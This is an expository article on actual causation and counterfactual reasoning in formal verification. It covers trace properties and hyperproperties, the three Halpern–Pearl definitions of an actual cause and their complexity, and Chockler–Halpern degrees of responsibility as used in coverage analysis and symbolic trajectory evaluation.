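# Actual causation and counterfactual checking in formal verification

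## What one execution of a system can and cannot show

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system, such as a circuit, communication protocol, program or machine controller, meets a stated requirement. Model checking is a largely automatic form of verification. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a specification in a logical language, and a program called a model checker searches everything the model can do. If the system violates the specification, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is an execution in which the violation occurs.

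People who have to repair a system, or answer for it, usually want to know which event caused a failure and whether the failure would have happened anyway. The first question is about actual causation, meaning what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as opposed to a general tendency, such as that of smoking to cause cancer. The second is counterfactual because its answer depends on what would have happened under another input or decision. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey by Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), notes that model checking provides knowledge that a system meets or violates its specification, but usually no understanding of why.

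### Systems, traces and temporal logic

Most of this work concerns reactive systems, which run without end and at each step take inputs from their environment and produce outputs. The standard model is a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state; a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and combination of inputs; and a labelling that attaches outputs to states (or, in another version, to transitions). If there is always exactly one next state, the machine is deterministic, and the sequence of inputs determines its states and outputs.

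A trace is a step-by-step record of one execution. In the usual notation, each pair of braces lists what is true at one step, and a raised ω means that the step repeats for ever. So {request}{grant}^ω describes an execution with a request at the first step and a grant at every later step. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat an execution that stops as one whose final state repeats for ever, so all their traces are infinite.

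Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for requirements on traces. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The formula G(request → F grant) means that whenever there is a request, there is eventually a grant. The formula ¬fail U alarm means that an alarm eventually comes and there is no failure before it.

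*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) describes a small arbiter, a device that shares a resource between two users. Once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets a grant again. This can violate the specification F g₂, "user 2 eventually gets a grant". One counterexample is the trace {r₁, r₂, g₁}^ω, in which both users make requests at every step and only user 1 gets grants. The trace proves the violation, but because r₁ and r₂ appear together at every step, it does not show that user 1's first request was enough to shut user 2 out permanently. Establishing that requires examining the arbiter itself.

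A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails on its own. Formally, it is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. Clarkson and Schneider give the example "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." Anyone can check a single trace against this rule without knowing what else the system might do. Every LTL formula describes a trace property, even when it serves as a learning agent's objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines such a formula as true or false of each individual trajectory.

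### Requirements that compare executions

Some requirements cannot be checked one execution at a time. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time. Requiring a mean under one second in each execution is a trace property, but requiring a mean under one second across all executions together is not, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast. Another example is noninterference, a computer security requirement that commands from users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. Under noninterference, a trace is acceptable only if the system also has a trace with the high-clearance commands deleted and the same low-clearance observations.

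Clarkson and Schneider coined the word hyperproperty for requirements on a system's whole set of traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of the members. Engineers often develop a system by refinement, starting from a loose design and removing traces. This can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that chooses freely whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are independent of the secret. A refinement that always outputs the secret bit leaks it.

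HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, is LTL with the phrases "for all traces" (∀π) and "there is a trace" (∃π) in front, and with a mark on each proposition for the trace it belongs to. A standard example is observational determinism:

∀π ∀π′. G(in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)

The formula means that for any two traces, if the public inputs always agree, then the public outputs always agree. A counterexample therefore has to consist of two traces. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) works through a system where neither trace has any public input, yet the public outputs differ at the second step. The difference is caused by a secret input, which does not occur in the formula. So a pair of traces, like a single trace, can prove a violation without identifying its cause.

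### Two machines with the same trace

Two machines each have inputs a and b and the single output "fail". Both begin in a working state. The first moves to a failed state as soon as a arrives, stays there permanently, and ignores b. The second does the same when b arrives and ignores a. If a and b arrive together at the first step and nothing arrives afterwards, both machines produce the trace {a, b}{fail}^ω.

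The basic test for whether an input *a* caused the failure is to remove *a*, keep the other inputs the same, and see whether the failure still occurs. The formal definitions refine this test.

| Inputs at the first step | First machine at the next step | Second machine at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | failure | failure |
| b only | no failure | failure |
| a only | failure | no failure |
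| neither | no failure | no failure |

Removing a prevents the failure in the first machine but not in the second, so a caused the failure only in the first.

Suppose a set P of traces contains exactly the executions in which a caused the failure. Then P must contain the first machine's execution and exclude the second's. But the two executions are the same trace, so no such P can exist.

This argument also applies to languages for trace properties that are more expressive than LTL. LTL can express order in time, and both ¬fail U a and ¬fail U b hold on the trace above in both machines. Quantified propositional temporal logic can express every regular trace property, roughly those that a finite automaton can recognise, but *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) points out that it still cannot compare executions with one another.

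One way around the argument is to list internal states in the trace as well. If the designers had given the two failed states different names, the records would then differ. Clarkson and Schneider leave open what a state contains, so their framework permits this. But whoever writes "failed because of a" into the log has to know that it is true, and that knowledge comes from the machine's transition function.

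For each machine taken alone, the executions in which a at the first step caused a failure at the second do form a set. The first machine's set contains all of its traces that begin with a, and the second machine's set is empty. No single set is right for both, so whether a caused the failure depends on the system model as well as the execution. Published definitions reflect this. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) opens with the question of which request caused the failure in a trace much like the one above, {start}{request₁}{request₂}{failure}^ω. Its definition requires the trace, the system, and a similarity relation, which is an ordering that determines which alternative traces count as closest to the observed one.

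How much of the system does the test need? In the two-machine case the set of all traces is enough. Let π be the observed trace. Then a caused the failure if the system satisfies

∃π′. ¬a_π′ ∧ X G(a_π ↔ a_π′) ∧ G(b_π ↔ b_π′) ∧ X ¬fail_π′

In words, there is another trace with no a at the first step, the same inputs otherwise, and no failure at the second step. The first machine has such a trace and the second has none. We can therefore express causal questions as hyperproperties but not as trace properties. Some definitions require more than a list of traces. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition lets the analyst hold other variables at their observed values during the test. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues observe that this changes the system's dynamics, so the analyst also needs a machine that can be altered. Even so, *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and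 colleagues, 2022) turns the question of whether a given property is a cause into a model-checking problem for hyperproperties.

Whether observations can replace the model depends on which runs are observed. A single run with b alone distinguishes the two machines, but a thousand more runs in which a and b arrive together do not help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this sort for structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that fix each variable's value from other variables and outside inputs. The result concerns pairs of a model and a context (the values of the outside inputs) that agree with one another on everything observed but differ once someone intervenes, that is, sets a variable by hand. If the data never include the configurations on which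 two candidates differ, more data of the same kind cannot decide between them.

Their experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond toy machines. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with the size of the number. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same type, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Interventions can resolve such ambiguity, and the researchers give a procedure that certifies when the remaining candidate models agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. A causal verdict still depends on the model behind it, and a wrong model can fit every trace so far, so the certificate holds only if the true system is among the candidates. In a test where a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates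 relied on, twenty random checks refuted 69% of the certificates that covered interventions on that unit.

### Doing no worse than inaction

The same argument applies to a requirement that many people would like to place on an automatic controller, that the result of its actions should be no worse than if it had done nothing. For example, a controller can open the floodgate of a dam, which always floods a field. In one execution, it rains, the controller opens the gate, and the field floods, giving the trace {rain, open}{field}^ω.

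In one system the dam is strong. Had the gate stayed shut, nothing would have happened, and the controller ruined a field for no reason. In another the dam is weak, and with the gate shut in the rain it would have burst and flooded the town. There the controller did much less harm than inaction would have done. Both systems produce the same trace, so again no set of traces can contain exactly the executions in which the controller did no worse than nothing. The missing information is the outcome of an execution that never took place. (What counts as harm, and whether inaction is the right baseline, are separate disputes.)

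HyperLTL has a ready pattern for the comparison. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, states a security requirement called noninference as follows: for every trace there is another in which a dummy value replaces all secret inputs while the public inputs and outputs stay the same. With "gate shut" as the dummy value, and "no worse" in place of "the same", this becomes

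∀π ∃π′. G(¬open_π′ ∧ (rain_π ↔ rain_π′)) ∧ (F town_π → F town_π′) ∧ (F field_π → F(field_π′ ∨ town_π′))

Every execution has a counterpart with the same weather in which the gate is always shut. If the town floods in the original execution, it also floods in the counterpart. If the field floods in the original, the field or the town floods in the counterpart.

The formula settles some matters that the English sentence leaves open. It holds the weather fixed, which is reasonable for rain but much less so for an environment that reacts to the controller, such as other drivers on a road. It also uses ∃π′, "there is a trace". In a deterministic system, only one trace has the gate shut under given weather. If chance or an unmodelled factor decides whether the dam bursts, there are several, and the controller is excused if even one of them is bad enough. "For all traces" would be much stricter.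 Where probabilities are available, it may be better to compare how likely the bad outcomes are than to use either quantifier. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that compare probabilities across different policies, or rules for choosing actions.

### Explaining one execution and constraining all of them

Checking whether the controller did harm on one rainy day starts from an observed trace and varies only the alternatives to it, whereas requiring that the controller never does harm is a condition on all traces. Baier and colleagues draw a related distinction between backward analysis, which starts from an effect that has already occurred, and forward analysis, which examines what effects events could have across a system's possible behaviour.

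A system can violate the requirement even when the execution under review is blameless. With the weak dam, opening the gate in the rain was the better choice, but if the same controller also opens the gate on a dry day, it floods the field needlessly and the system violates the requirement. A good verdict on one execution therefore does not show that the requirement holds, though a bad verdict is enough to refute it if the verdict and the requirement use the same comparison.

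Imposing the requirement on every execution also takes more computation. According to the results Finkbeiner collects, checking a formula with only "for all" in front, such as observational determinism, needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the size of the system model. A single switch from "for all" to "there is", as in the floodgate formula, raises this to polynomial memory, and each additional switch adds an exponential. The switch also makes counterexamples less informative. Refuting "there is a trace" requires ruling out every trace of the system, so the model checker that Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues use returns only the traces for the "for all" part. For the floodgate, it would return the execution in which the controller acted but not the one in which it did nothing.

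In a deterministic system, an engineer can avoid both drawbacks. Only one trace has the gate shut under given weather, so the engineer can equivalently require that, for all pairs of traces, if the second has the same weather as the first and the gate always shut, then the first is no worse than the second. This version has no switch between quantifiers, and a counterexample to it contains both executions. However, it can hold trivially if the system model contains only what the controller really does. For example, a controller that opens the gate whenever it rains never produces a rainy execution with the gate shut, so the formula has nothing to compare on rainy days. The modeller has to add the executions in which the controller stays idle, for instance through an input that switches it off, and model correctly what the dam would do in them.

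## The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause, 2001 to 2015

In the two-machine example, the test for a cause was to remove an event and see whether the failure still occurred. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because an event counts as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred but for that event. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the outcome anyway. In the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy had not thrown hers. The but-for test therefore does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

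Philosophers call this preemption. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther think that preemption refutes the simple counterfactual account of causation, though they mention one philosopher who still defended that account in 2004. Preemption is common in engineered systems because engineers install backups on purpose. If a faulty sensor shuts a machine down one second before a timer would have, the sensor fault fails the but-for test even though it caused the shutdown.

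In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that handles such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Much of the later work on causes in verification starts from one of these three versions.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The definition applies to a structural causal model, M. Its exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and its endogenous variables take theirs from the model's equations. A context, u, fixes the values of all the exogenous variables.

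The obvious model of the bottle has the equation BS = ST ∨ BT: the bottle shatters (BS) if Suzy throws (ST) or Billy throws (BT). This treats the two children identically, so it cannot represent the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first. Halpern and Pearl added the variables SH, "Suzy's rock hits the bottle", and BH, "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations are then:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

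BS = SH ∨ BH

The context determines who throws. If both do, then ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. The formula [ST ← 0](BS = 1) means that the bottle would shatter if someone set ST to 0. This is true here because SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Equations work in one direction only, so setting SH does not change ST.

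Halpern and Pearl considered only models without feedback, whose endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. Such a model has exactly one solution in each context. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, count this among the overly strict assumptions of existing frameworks, and it seems awkward for reactive systems, whose outputs can affect their later inputs. One common remedy is to use a separate variable for each quantity at each time step, as Halpern and Pearl did in 2005 in one version of the bottle model. Another is to allow several solutions. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, apply the definition to networks of arguments that attack one another, sometimes in cycles, and distinguish effects that hold in every solution from those that hold in at least one.

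Halpern and Pearl define causes using a model that already contains causal relationships. They argued that this is not circular because the model's equations express general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, which can be used with the definition to determine what caused one particular fire. In verification, the general knowledge comes from the system model, although turning that model into equations takes additional work.

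### Three conditions, and three versions of the second

The candidate cause is an event X = x, where X may be one variable or several, and the effect is a formula φ. X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x, possibly under a contingency, which means that the analyst holds a set W of other variables at chosen values during the test.
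- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2. In 2001, Halpern and Pearl divided the endogenous variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z. They required that there be values x′ for X and w for W such that:

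(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, so the effect disappears when X changes and the analyst holds W at w

(b) whichever subset Z′ of Z the analyst also resets to its actual values, written z\*, the effect remains if X keeps its value: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ

Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. For Suzy's throw, the contingency is that Billy does not throw, in which case the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. Part (a) alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, under the contingency that Suzy does not throw. Part (b) rules this out, because the bottle stays whole if Billy throws, Suzy does not, and the analyst resets BH to its actual value of 0.

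Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case in which the contingencies were too permissive. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of the gun is a cause of the death, because one can suppose that B shoots and C does not. The updated version of 2005 therefore requires part (b) to hold for every subset of the contingency as well:

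(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ for all subsets W′ of W and Z′ of Z

Now it is enough to suppose that C does not shoot. B does not shoot either, as in reality, so the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. A's action is therefore not a cause.

In one of the counterexamples that followed, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, but it counts as a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions because the victim's survival would depend on it if the assassin had used the poison. To exclude such contingencies, Halpern and others tried ranking situations by how normal they are. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) called the problem a serious defect and combined the definition with a theory of defaults.

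Ranking by normality did not always help. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks join again further on. If both tracks are blocked, the switch makes no difference to whether the train arrives, but it counts as a cause of the train's failure to arrive if we suppose that the left track is clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the ranking does not exclude this contingency.

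Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, instead allowed the analyst to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. In this modified version, AC2 requires a set W and a value x′ such that:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ, where w\* stands for the actual values of W

Part (b) is no longer necessary. Keeping X and W at their actual values changes nothing, so φ holds automatically.

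Halpern and Pearl had considered this restriction in 2001 and decided it was too narrow because of cases such as two arsonists who each drop a match when either match would have burned down the forest. To make the fire depend on one match, one must suppose that the other arsonist did not drop his, which is not what happened. Under the modified version, the two matches together are a cause, and each match is only "part of a cause". Halpern accepted this result and argued that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. The modified version also distinguishes this fire from one that needed both matches, where each match is a cause by itself. Under the earlier versions, each match is a cause in both cases.

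Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions. Halpern proved that any single event that is part of a cause under the modified (2015) version is a cause under both earlier ones, so the modified version is the strictest.

### Suzy's throw under the 2015 version

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
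| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered. AC3 holds because her throw is a single event. AC2 holds when W contains only BH, whose actual value was 0 because Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If ST is 0 and BH stays at 0, neither rock hits and the bottle does not shatter. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause.

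Removing Billy's throw changes none of the later variables, because BH was already 0. Holding some of them at their actual values therefore makes no difference. The bottle shatters under every permitted contingency, so Billy's throw is not a cause. It is not part of a larger cause either, since by Halpern's theorem it would then be a cause under the 2001 version, which it is not.

The definition can identify more than one event as a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) lists both Suzy's throw and the impact of her rock as causes of the shattering.

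In the third row of the table, Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, yet his rock does not hit. This could never happen in the unaltered model, so the definition needs a model that the analyst can alter, not just a list of traces.

Suzy caused the bottle to shatter, but it would have shattered even if she had done nothing, so an action can cause damage without being worse than inaction. If a controller's action leads to damage that inaction would have prevented, however, the action is a but-for cause and so a cause under all three versions. A rule that a controller must never cause damage is therefore stricter than a rule that it must do no worse than inaction, and the definition of an actual cause does not by itself express the weaker rule.

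### How hard it is to decide whether something is a cause

In 2002, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz worked out the computational complexity of deciding causation under the 2001 version. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues did the same for the 2005 version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), and Halpern did so for his own 2015 version.

| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this combination of events a cause? |
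|---|---|---|
| Original, 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Causes are always single events |
| Updated, 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified, 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For a single event under the modified version, the proof consists of the set W and the alternative value x′, and checking it means solving the equations once. "Complete" means a problem is as hard as any in its class. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, but a tool can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and SAT solvers are often fast in practice.

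For a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, even checking a proposed proof is hard. If there are n variables besides X, part (b) of the updated definition must hold for 2ⁿ combinations of W′ and Z′ for each contingency, which is over a million when n is 20. A tool must either use a solver for statements of the form "there is a contingency such that, for all subsets ...", or call a SAT solver many times.

The D classes arise from AC3. To confirm that a combination of events is a cause, a tool has to find a contingency for the combination (AC2) and show that no smaller part of the combination has one (AC3). Under the modified version, one SAT search must succeed and another must fail. Under the updated version, both searches are of the harder type. Causes are always single events under the original version, and Halpern showed in 2008 that this does not hold under the updated version, contrary to what he and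 Pearl had believed.

These results concern checking one candidate cause. Finding all the causes of an outcome is a larger task, and responsibility scores may depend on the complete list. According to Woydt and colleagues, one earlier exact method returns only a single smallest cause and works only with two-valued variables, while another handles more kinds of model but may miss causes. Their algorithm starts from the absence of the outcome and works backwards to the combinations of values that would prevent it, and they prove that it finds every cause under the modified version. It takes exponential time in the worst case. In their experiments it was practical on random models with up to 15 variables, whereas a trace of ten signals over a hundred steps has a thousand variables if each signal has one at each step.

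### Disagreement over the definition

No version has won general acceptance. Fischer reports in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* that there is broad consensus that causal models are a good tool for representing actual causation, but none on how to define it within them. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition was the right one, and that the best one could hope to do was show that it was useful.

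Much of the argument relies on examples, and some of them support going back to the 2001 version. Halpern and Pearl abandoned that version because of examples like the prisoner's death, whose equation has the form Y = (X ∧ D) ∨ A. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) examines six variations on this equation and finds that, of the definitions it compares, only the 2001 version and one of its own give verdicts that are both plausible and consistent across small changes to the story.

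The versions of the definition sometimes disagree in ways that would matter in court. Halpern described two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes under every version. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified version. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause, but only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern noted that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and doubted that this should depend on what A could have dumped. He suggested using degrees of responsibility and blame in such cases.

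In other cases all three versions give the same doubtful answer. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. If the poisoning is held fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But if the bodyguard had done nothing, there would have been no poison. A controller that creates a danger and then removes it would likewise count as a cause of the safe outcome. Halpern again appealed to normality, since a world in which the assassin uses the poison without the antidote contradicts the story.

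Halpern and Pearl often replied to counterexamples by arguing that the model was at fault. If a remote possibility produces a strange verdict, perhaps it should not be in the model, and if two stories with the same equations seem to have different causes, the model needs more variables. This is reasonable, but it means that two engineers who model the same event differently could find different causes. In the train example with both tracks clear, switching tracks is not a cause of the train's arrival under the modified definition if the variables record whether each track is blocked. It is a cause if they record which track the train took, because one can then hold "the train did not take the left track" fixed while setting the switch to the left, so that the train takes neither track and does not arrive.

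Another response is to expect less of a definition. A British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of Halpern's later book *Actual Causality* says that no theory will win unanimous agreement on every case, but that a theory should solve the cases it is meant for without violating fundamental judgements about causality and responsibility. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) looks for what the definitions have in common. In its account, A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some appropriate C. This account is equivalent to the modified version when A, B and C are restricted to combinations of simple events, but it also applies in frameworks other than causal models.

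Pluralists such as Fischer doubt that there is only one concept to define. On this view, someone debugging a program and someone assigning legal liability could reasonably use different definitions. Researchers already use different versions. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) presents all three. Woydt and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the modified one, while Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, looks for faulty circuit components with contingencies that change other variables from their actual values, as the 2001 version allows. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues report that the updated version gives more intuitive results than the original for finding what in a program's code makes it violate its specification. The choice can change what an engineer sees. If either of two faults would have been enough to violate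 the specification, a tool using the 2001 or 2005 version lists each fault as a cause, whereas one using the 2015 version may list only the pair.

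## Responsibility as a measure of what a specification tests, from 2003

One of the earliest uses of the Halpern–Pearl definition in model checking was to analyze successful checks. When a system satisfies its specification, most model checkers only report success, and the engineer has no counterexample to study. But a system can satisfy its specification for reasons that have little to do with whether it works, such as a mistake in the specification or the system model.

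### Passing for the wrong reason

The specification G(request → F grant) requires a grant after every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies it, even if the system cannot give a grant. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites an IBM team's experience that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. According to the team, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

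To detect vacuity, a tool replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and checks the system again. Replacing "F grant" with "false" turns the example into "there is never a request". If the system still passes, the original result did not depend on the part about grants.

A specification can also pass for a good reason and still leave much of the system unchecked. In software testing, coverage measures how much of a program the tests reached. That measure does not work for model checking, because a model checker may visit every state, even those that do not affect the result. Researchers therefore use a mutation test. Baier and colleagues describe coverage checks as making small changes to the system, whereas vacuity checks make them to the specification.

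The standard mutation test starts with a system K that satisfies a specification φ. The tool picks a state w and a proposition q, flips the value of q in w, and checks φ again. If the altered system violates φ, φ covers w with respect to q. If many states remain uncovered, the specification may be missing requirements, or the system may contain parts it does not need. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (2008), report that this analysis has found design errors in industry that early verification had missed.

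The mutation test has the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose a system has one execution, {request}{grant}{grant}{}^ω, with a separate state for each of the first three steps and a fourth state that repeats forever.

| Change to the system | G(request → F grant) |
|---|---|
| None | satisfied |
| Remove the first grant | satisfied |
| Remove the second grant | satisfied |
| Remove both grants | violated |

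Either grant is enough to satisfy the specification, so it still holds when one is removed, and the test counts both states as uncovered. The test gives the same result for a state that has nothing to do with requests and grants.

### Counting the changes

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a finer measure in 2003. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as

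1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that someone must change before the outcome depends on the event. If the outcome already depends on the event, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If no contingency makes the outcome depend on it, the event is not a cause and its degree is 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has degree of responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, a voter becomes critical only after five others have switched sides and made the score 6–5, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. After a 1001–0 win, the degree would be 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

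The same calculation distinguishes the two grants from irrelevant states. Removing the second grant takes one change and makes the specification depend on the first, so the first grant has degree 1/2. By symmetry, so does the second. The fourth state has no grant, and adding one there could never violate the specification, so its degree is 0.

The 2015 version of the definition rules out contingencies like these. Chockler kept to an earlier version in 2016 because the existing applications in verification relied on it.

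The degree also depends on how much the model includes. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, each throw has degree 1/2. If the model records that Suzy's rock arrived first, her throw has degree 1, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern point out that Suzy's degree falls back to 1/2 if one rejects this contingency as too unrealistic.

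A similar choice arises with the two grants. Some would say that only the first grant matters, because it answers the request. An alternative definition of coverage from 1999 was based on this view, and its inventors thought it fitted their intuitions better. Chockler and colleagues reproduce this definition by adding variables that record where the system first fulfils the requirement, just as the variables for the two rocks record which one hit the bottle.

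### Computing the degree for a system

To apply the measure to a system, Chockler and colleagues use one variable for each state's value of q. State w is a cause of φ if there is a set of other states such that flipping q in those states leaves φ true, but also flipping q in w makes φ false. The size of the smallest such set is k. In one of their examples, a state whose grant is necessary has degree 1, three states have degree 1/3 each because a grant in any one of them would be enough, and a fifth state has degree 0 because its value of "grant" has no effect.

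This needs no causal knowledge beyond the state graph that the model checker already has. None of the variables depends on another, so most of the difficulties with preemption disappear. But the alternatives are altered systems, some of which nobody could or would build, rather than other executions of the same system. The degree of responsibility therefore measures how the satisfaction of a specification depends on the design, not which event in a particular run led to the result.

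Chockler and colleagues translate the system and a specification into a Boolean circuit whose inputs are the labels of the states and whose output is 1 if the system satisfies the specification. This works for specifications in computation tree logic, a language with phrases such as "on every path" and "on some path". The circuit's size is proportional to the system's size times the specification's length.

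Finding the exact degree is hard. For models with two-valued variables, the problem is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. A program can solve problems in this class by asking an NP solver a number of questions that grows with the logarithm of the input's size. To find the degree, the program repeatedly asks whether it is at least some value, halving the range of possible answers each time. The researchers prove the problem is this hard by showing that any method for computing degrees could also find the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a network, a well-known hard problem. If variables can take more than two values, Chockler and Halpern show that the solver must handle Σ₂ᴾ problems instead.

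Engineers often don't need a label's exact degree of responsibility, only whether it reaches some threshold. Chockler and colleagues expect thresholds of 1/2 or 1/3 to be the most interesting in practice. To decide whether the degree is at least 1/3, a tool can try every set of up to two other labels. A system with 1,000 labels has about 500,000 such sets, and checking each one takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

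Read-once formulas, in which each variable occurs only once, also have a fast exact method. The circuit is then a tree, and one pass from the inputs to the output is enough. Giving each occurrence of a variable its own name makes any formula read-once, but this can change the answer. In (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), with all variables true, p has degree 1. After renaming, the formula is (p₀ ∧ q) ∨ (p₁ ∧ r), and p₀ has degree 1/2 because p₁ is now a backup. The second answer is better if the two occurrences come from separate components that can fail independently.

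### Choosing what to refine in a hardware check

*Efficient Automatic STE Refinement Using Responsibility* (Chockler, Grumberg and Yadgar, 2008) uses the degree of responsibility differently, in a hardware verification technique called symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE). *New Approaches to Model Checking and to 3-Valued Abstraction and Refinement* (Yadgar, 2010) describes the method and its results in detail.

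Symbolic trajectory evaluation simulates a circuit over a fixed number of clock cycles. Each input can be 0, 1, a symbolic variable that stands for either, or X, meaning "unknown". X saves work because the tool can ignore the logic behind it. But if too many inputs are X, the outputs that matter may also be X, and the check is inconclusive. Someone then has to replace some of the X inputs with symbolic variables. Replacing too many can exhaust time or memory, and replacing the wrong ones leaves the result unknown. Engineers traditionally chose the inputs by hand, although Tzoref and Grumberg, in *Automatic Refinement and Vacuity Detection for Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation*, had already presented an automatic technique.

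In the responsibility method, the effect is that an output may be unknown, and the possible causes are the unknown inputs. Fixing the value of an input has weight 1 if the input has a symbolic variable and weight 2 if it is unknown. An unknown input has degree of responsibility 2/(s + 2), where s is the lowest total weight of other changes after which the unknown output depends on that input. The tool gives symbolic variables to the inputs with the highest degree and repeats the simulation until the result is definite.

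Yadgar's algorithm computes this degree exactly if the circuit is a tree, and approximately if signals branch and meet again. In one of his examples, a multiplexer outputs d₁ if the control input c is 1 and d₂ if c is 0. When all three inputs are unknown, the algorithm gives c a degree of 1/2 and each data input 1/3, so the tool refines c first.

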